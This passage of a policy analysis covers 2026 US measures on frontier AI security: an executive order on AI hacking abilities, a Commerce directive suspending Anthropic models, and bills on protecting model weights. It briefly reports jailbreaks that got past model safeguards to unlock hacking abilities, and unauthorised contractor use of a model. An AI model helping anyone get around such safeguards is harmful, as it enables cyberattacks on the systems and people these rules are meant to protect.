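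A contract or regulation could make a list of controls binding by citing it, as the Commerce Department's January 2025 export rule did with the NSA's voluntary advice. The Defense Department could do the same in the contract rules it has to write under Section 1513.

A large developer could also make all 262 of RAND's controls binding on itself under California's law by promising in its published framework to maintain them. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to use the list but leave it out of the framework.

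## 2026: the executive order, the export order and the bills in Congress

In 2026, Congress began to debate bills that might lead to a legally binding list of controls. The White House and the Commerce Department acted first, after models became good enough at hacking to worry national security officials.

### Models that find software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that outsiders gained access to that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could find highly complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws.

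A thief has more reason to steal a model like this, and can use it in later thefts. Buying the Chrome flaw in RAND's example would use up half of a crime syndicate's $1 million budget. If a stolen model could find such flaws cheaply, the syndicate could attempt attacks that RAND expected only from states. A developer that had just reached SL3 might then no longer be able to stop criminals.

The Trump administration reportedly debated its response for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that an early draft of an executive order asked developers to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June shortened this to 30 days.

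### Executive Order 14409

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

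The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let organisations such as critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences early. The order does not allow agencies to make this framework a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

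The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it doesn't direct any agency to check how developers guard their weights. In practice, it helps only indirectly. A new clearinghouse, run with volunteers from industry, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and faster fixes would close one of the routes on RAND's list. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That could include someone who used AI to break into a developer's systems, though a foreign intelligence officer would rarely end up in an American court.

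### Does early access make theft easier?

The order requires "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government gets access to a model. How much protection is appropriate depends on what "access" means, which the order doesn't specify.

If officials query the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, there is no new copy to steal. The danger is then that someone misuses the accounts, as the contractors did who used Mythos Preview without permission and needed only a flaw and an API key. This danger is greater if testers receive a version with weaker safeguards.

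If the government runs its own copy of a model, for example on a classified network, a thief has a second place to attack. If each site hypothetically had a 3% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 5.9%. The government site might be much better protected than the developer's and so add little risk, but the extra copy would still work against RAND's advice to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

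The test results need protection too. A list of the models that the NSA considers most dangerous would help a foreign intelligence service choose which ones to steal, so there is good reason to classify it.

Secrecy is harder to defend for the framework's other terms. As of August, the White House did not plan to publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much security "appropriate" cybersecurity requires. The government could keep the tests classified and still publish the minimum security for any site that holds a copy of a model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued more broadly that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and that neither lawmakers nor the public can see whether companies keep their own security commitments.

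### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence on Anthropic, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed such licences. The two orders did not conflict legally, because the disclaimer covers only the early-access framework and does not affect export law.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account. The letter, which the company received at 5:21 pm, required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) also reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models running. A US official confirmed that Commerce had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg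 Traurig.

The reason is less certain, since Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The published accounts all point to a jailbreak but disagree about how serious it was:

- Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that people already knew about. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.
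- RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon on a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. This made the White House worry about China's access to the model.
- Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, described a method that could expose unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

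None of these accounts involves stolen weights. The government was worried about what people could do with the models through ordinary access.

According to Mills, Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. Mills attributes the reversal to negotiated safeguards.

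### A fast but blunt tool

In June 2026 a single letter took effect within hours. Commerce did not have to publish a draft, invite comments or prove its case to a judge first. The 2025 diffusion rule, by contrast, gave exporters four months to comply with most of its terms, and Commerce never enforced it.

Mills calls the order the first direct use of US export controls on model weights, although the diffusion rule had already put a control on weights into the regulations. The June order also went further than that rule by stopping foreigners from using the models at all. Under the diffusion rule, customers abroad could use any model through an app as long as the weights stayed where they were.

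The order was blunt because it restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could not sort its customers that way at a few hours' notice, so American companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software also lost access. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might steal a model. The order shut out a Canadian security engineer at Anthropic, but an American colleague bribed by a foreign intelligence service would have kept access.

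Even so, the order showed that export law can give the government power over models stored in the United States, which the diffusion rule did not cover. Nearly every leading developer has foreign customers and foreign staff, so a licence that covers them is valuable. Commerce could in principle grant that licence only to companies that protect their weights to a certain standard, and check their security first.

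Commerce could easily misuse such a power if it could act in secret and without giving reasons. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about the process is valid even if the jailbreak was serious.

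### The First Amendment question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, may also limit export controls on models. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed that the rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before speech occurs. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

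Model weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and other people read. Training produces the weights, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a reasonable claim to be communicating something, but a company that keeps its weights secret has a much weaker claim.

The June order restricted the use of the models, so a free speech challenge might have focused on their answers. Foreign nationals living in the United States have free speech rights, and some of them use AI models to read, write and do research. The government would have replied that it was controlling a hacking tool and was not targeting anyone's opinions. The order ended too soon to set a precedent on this question.

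Rules against theft mostly don't raise this First Amendment problem, since a developer that wants to keep its weights private isn't trying to publish them. Laws that require developers to publish security frameworks are more open to legal challenge, because the amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.

### Three bills

On 4 June, two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would also have required the Government Accountability Office to audit the measures that protect model weights. Such an audit could have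 given Congress an independent view of developers' security without creating a regulator.

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its drafters then split it up. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, as listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

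Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, wrote the American AI Security Act. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September, and the two representatives introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for two classes of larger company | Developers of models that Commerce's rules would define |
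| Duties on weights | None reported for companies; a government audit of weight protection | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | None reported |
| Reports of theft | Large developers report "critical safety incidents" | All frontier developers report within 72 hours | None reported |
| Outside checks | Licensed private reviewers | Yearly audits, plus licensed reviewers for the largest companies | NSA review before release |
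| State laws | Would override those on model development for three years | Would override those on transparency, audits and incident reports | None reported |
| Status on 1 December 2026 | Split into separate bills | In committee | In committee |

The American AI Security Act would make government review of models before release compulsory, whereas Trump's order left it voluntary. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

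The reviews would show which models most need protection from spies, but they examine what a model can do, not how its developer stores it. They would also gather information about several companies' training methods in one agency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their levels for algorithmic insights to prevent that kind of concentration inside a single company, so the NSA would need to keep each developer's file separate.

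### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most important of the three for model theft. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which over the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The state laws' threshold is $500 million of revenue in a single year. The federal bill would therefore cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, but not one with no sales.

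The bill would let Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake, because training keeps getting more efficient. A model trained in 2029 with fewer than 10^26 operations could be more dangerous than any model covered in 2026, and Commerce would need a new act of Congress to include it.

The bill's clause on weights is almost the same as California's. It would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly includes the weights of a model that customers use through an app.

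The bill would close the worst gap in the state laws by treating unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

The reporting duty covers all frontier developers, large or small. A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, or up to $100 million after 100 days. Congress would receive only anonymous yearly totals, and the bill doesn't require Commerce to warn other developers. A report would be more useful if Commerce quickly told them how the thief got in.

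Large developers would have to be audited yearly on whether they follow their own frameworks. As in Illinois, the auditor would need access to experts in model safety but not specifically in computer security. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months.

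This second check is more useful for security because the licensed reviewer could object that 500 people is too many to have access, while the yearly auditor would only check whether the company had kept its promise to limit access to 500. But under the reviewer's standard, the company only has to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass with fairly weak protection.

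The reviewer also couldn't force a company to follow its recommendations. Within 14 days of a report, the company would have to explain what it has done or will do about them, and the reviewer would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill would fine companies for withholding information or missing these steps, but it doesn't expressly punish them for rejecting the advice. Commerce would know about the disagreement and could order a new assessment.

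The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could tie the suspension to missing security measures. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Weak protection of a dangerous model might qualify if spies were already inside the company's network, but it would be hard to call the risk imminent if the company was only careless.

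This power would replace improvised orders like the one in June. Commerce would have to state a preliminary basis for an order at once and would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem. The company could demand a hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order with evidence. The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only after making a new finding.

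The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still argue that an export order had a different ground, such as keeping a tool away from foreign armies.

A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model, but only the developer and people connected with it would have any reason to obey, so neither the order nor the penalties would stop a thief.

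### What the bill leaves to a later rule

The bill does not name a class of attacker or a single control. It gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements must address the security of weights. Two very different rules would satisfy this instruction:

> A framework shall describe how the developer limits access to its model weights.

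> A framework shall provide for measures that can withstand attacks by organised criminal groups and the developer's own staff, and shall adopt RAND's SL3 controls or equivalent ones.

The weaker rule would add almost nothing to California's law. The stronger rule would make a voluntary list of controls a federal requirement, and the yearly auditor could check each control. A developer might challenge the stronger rule in court, arguing that Congress had authorised requirements for a document but not for the security it describes. Congress could prevent that argument by adding one sentence to the bill.

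One good reason to leave the details to an agency is that attackers and defences change faster than statutes. The bill requires the under secretary to review the rules every year, which should help avoid the outdated guidance that weakened the chemical security programme. The under secretary could also start from RAND's list of controls for SL3.

The 180-day deadline is still tight. Commerce took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule under Biden's 2023 order and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. Under the bill, the department would have to set up a new office, publish a draft, consider comments and write three sets of rules in 180 days. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the minimum requirements would be due on 28 December and the companies' frameworks by 1 July 2028. If Commerce ran late, developers could publish their first frameworks before the minimum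 requirements existed.

### The effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states could argue from the word "new" that their existing laws survive.

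If it doesn't, there could be a gap in the supervision of developers. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to fine a company for breaking its Californian framework.

The ban may also be narrower than intended. It covers disclosure, audits and reports, but doesn't mention a direct duty to secure weights. A state could argue that it could still require two people to approve every access to the weights, or revive SB 1047's duty to provide reasonable protection. Developers would challenge such a law, and a court might decide that it was too closely tied to the subjects the ban covers.

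### Narrower bills on theft and insiders

Two smaller proposals focus on reporting. One of them, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about the theft of model weights, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would choose which models to cover based on their capabilities, which avoids the problem of a fixed computing threshold, but someone would have to test the models first.

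In the Senate, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer whose model they use spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, contractors would have to report how they vet staff, limit access and prevent weight theft, and recertify this at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected thefts, within 72 hours if national security was at acute risk.

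Like Biden's 2023 order, S. 5601 would require companies to describe their security but would not set a minimum standard. But the Pentagon could compare the answers when choosing a supplier, so a company with a poor answer might lose a contract. The approach depends on companies wanting to sell to the Pentagon. The department left Anthropic out of its May agreements with eight companies during a dispute over military use of Claude, and a developer that gave up such contracts could avoid the duty.

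### Prospects

In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The duty would resemble the one in SB 1047 and raise the same dispute about what "reasonable" means. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

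Later that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with Trump. The accord came three years after the companies' earlier promises to the government, the White House commitments.

The November elections changed the prospects for binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would expand incident reporting.

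Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the committees but will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. They may have a better chance of passing security rules if they attach them to the annual defence bill, which is how Congress enacted the Pentagon's contract requirements and the NSA's playbook in 2025.
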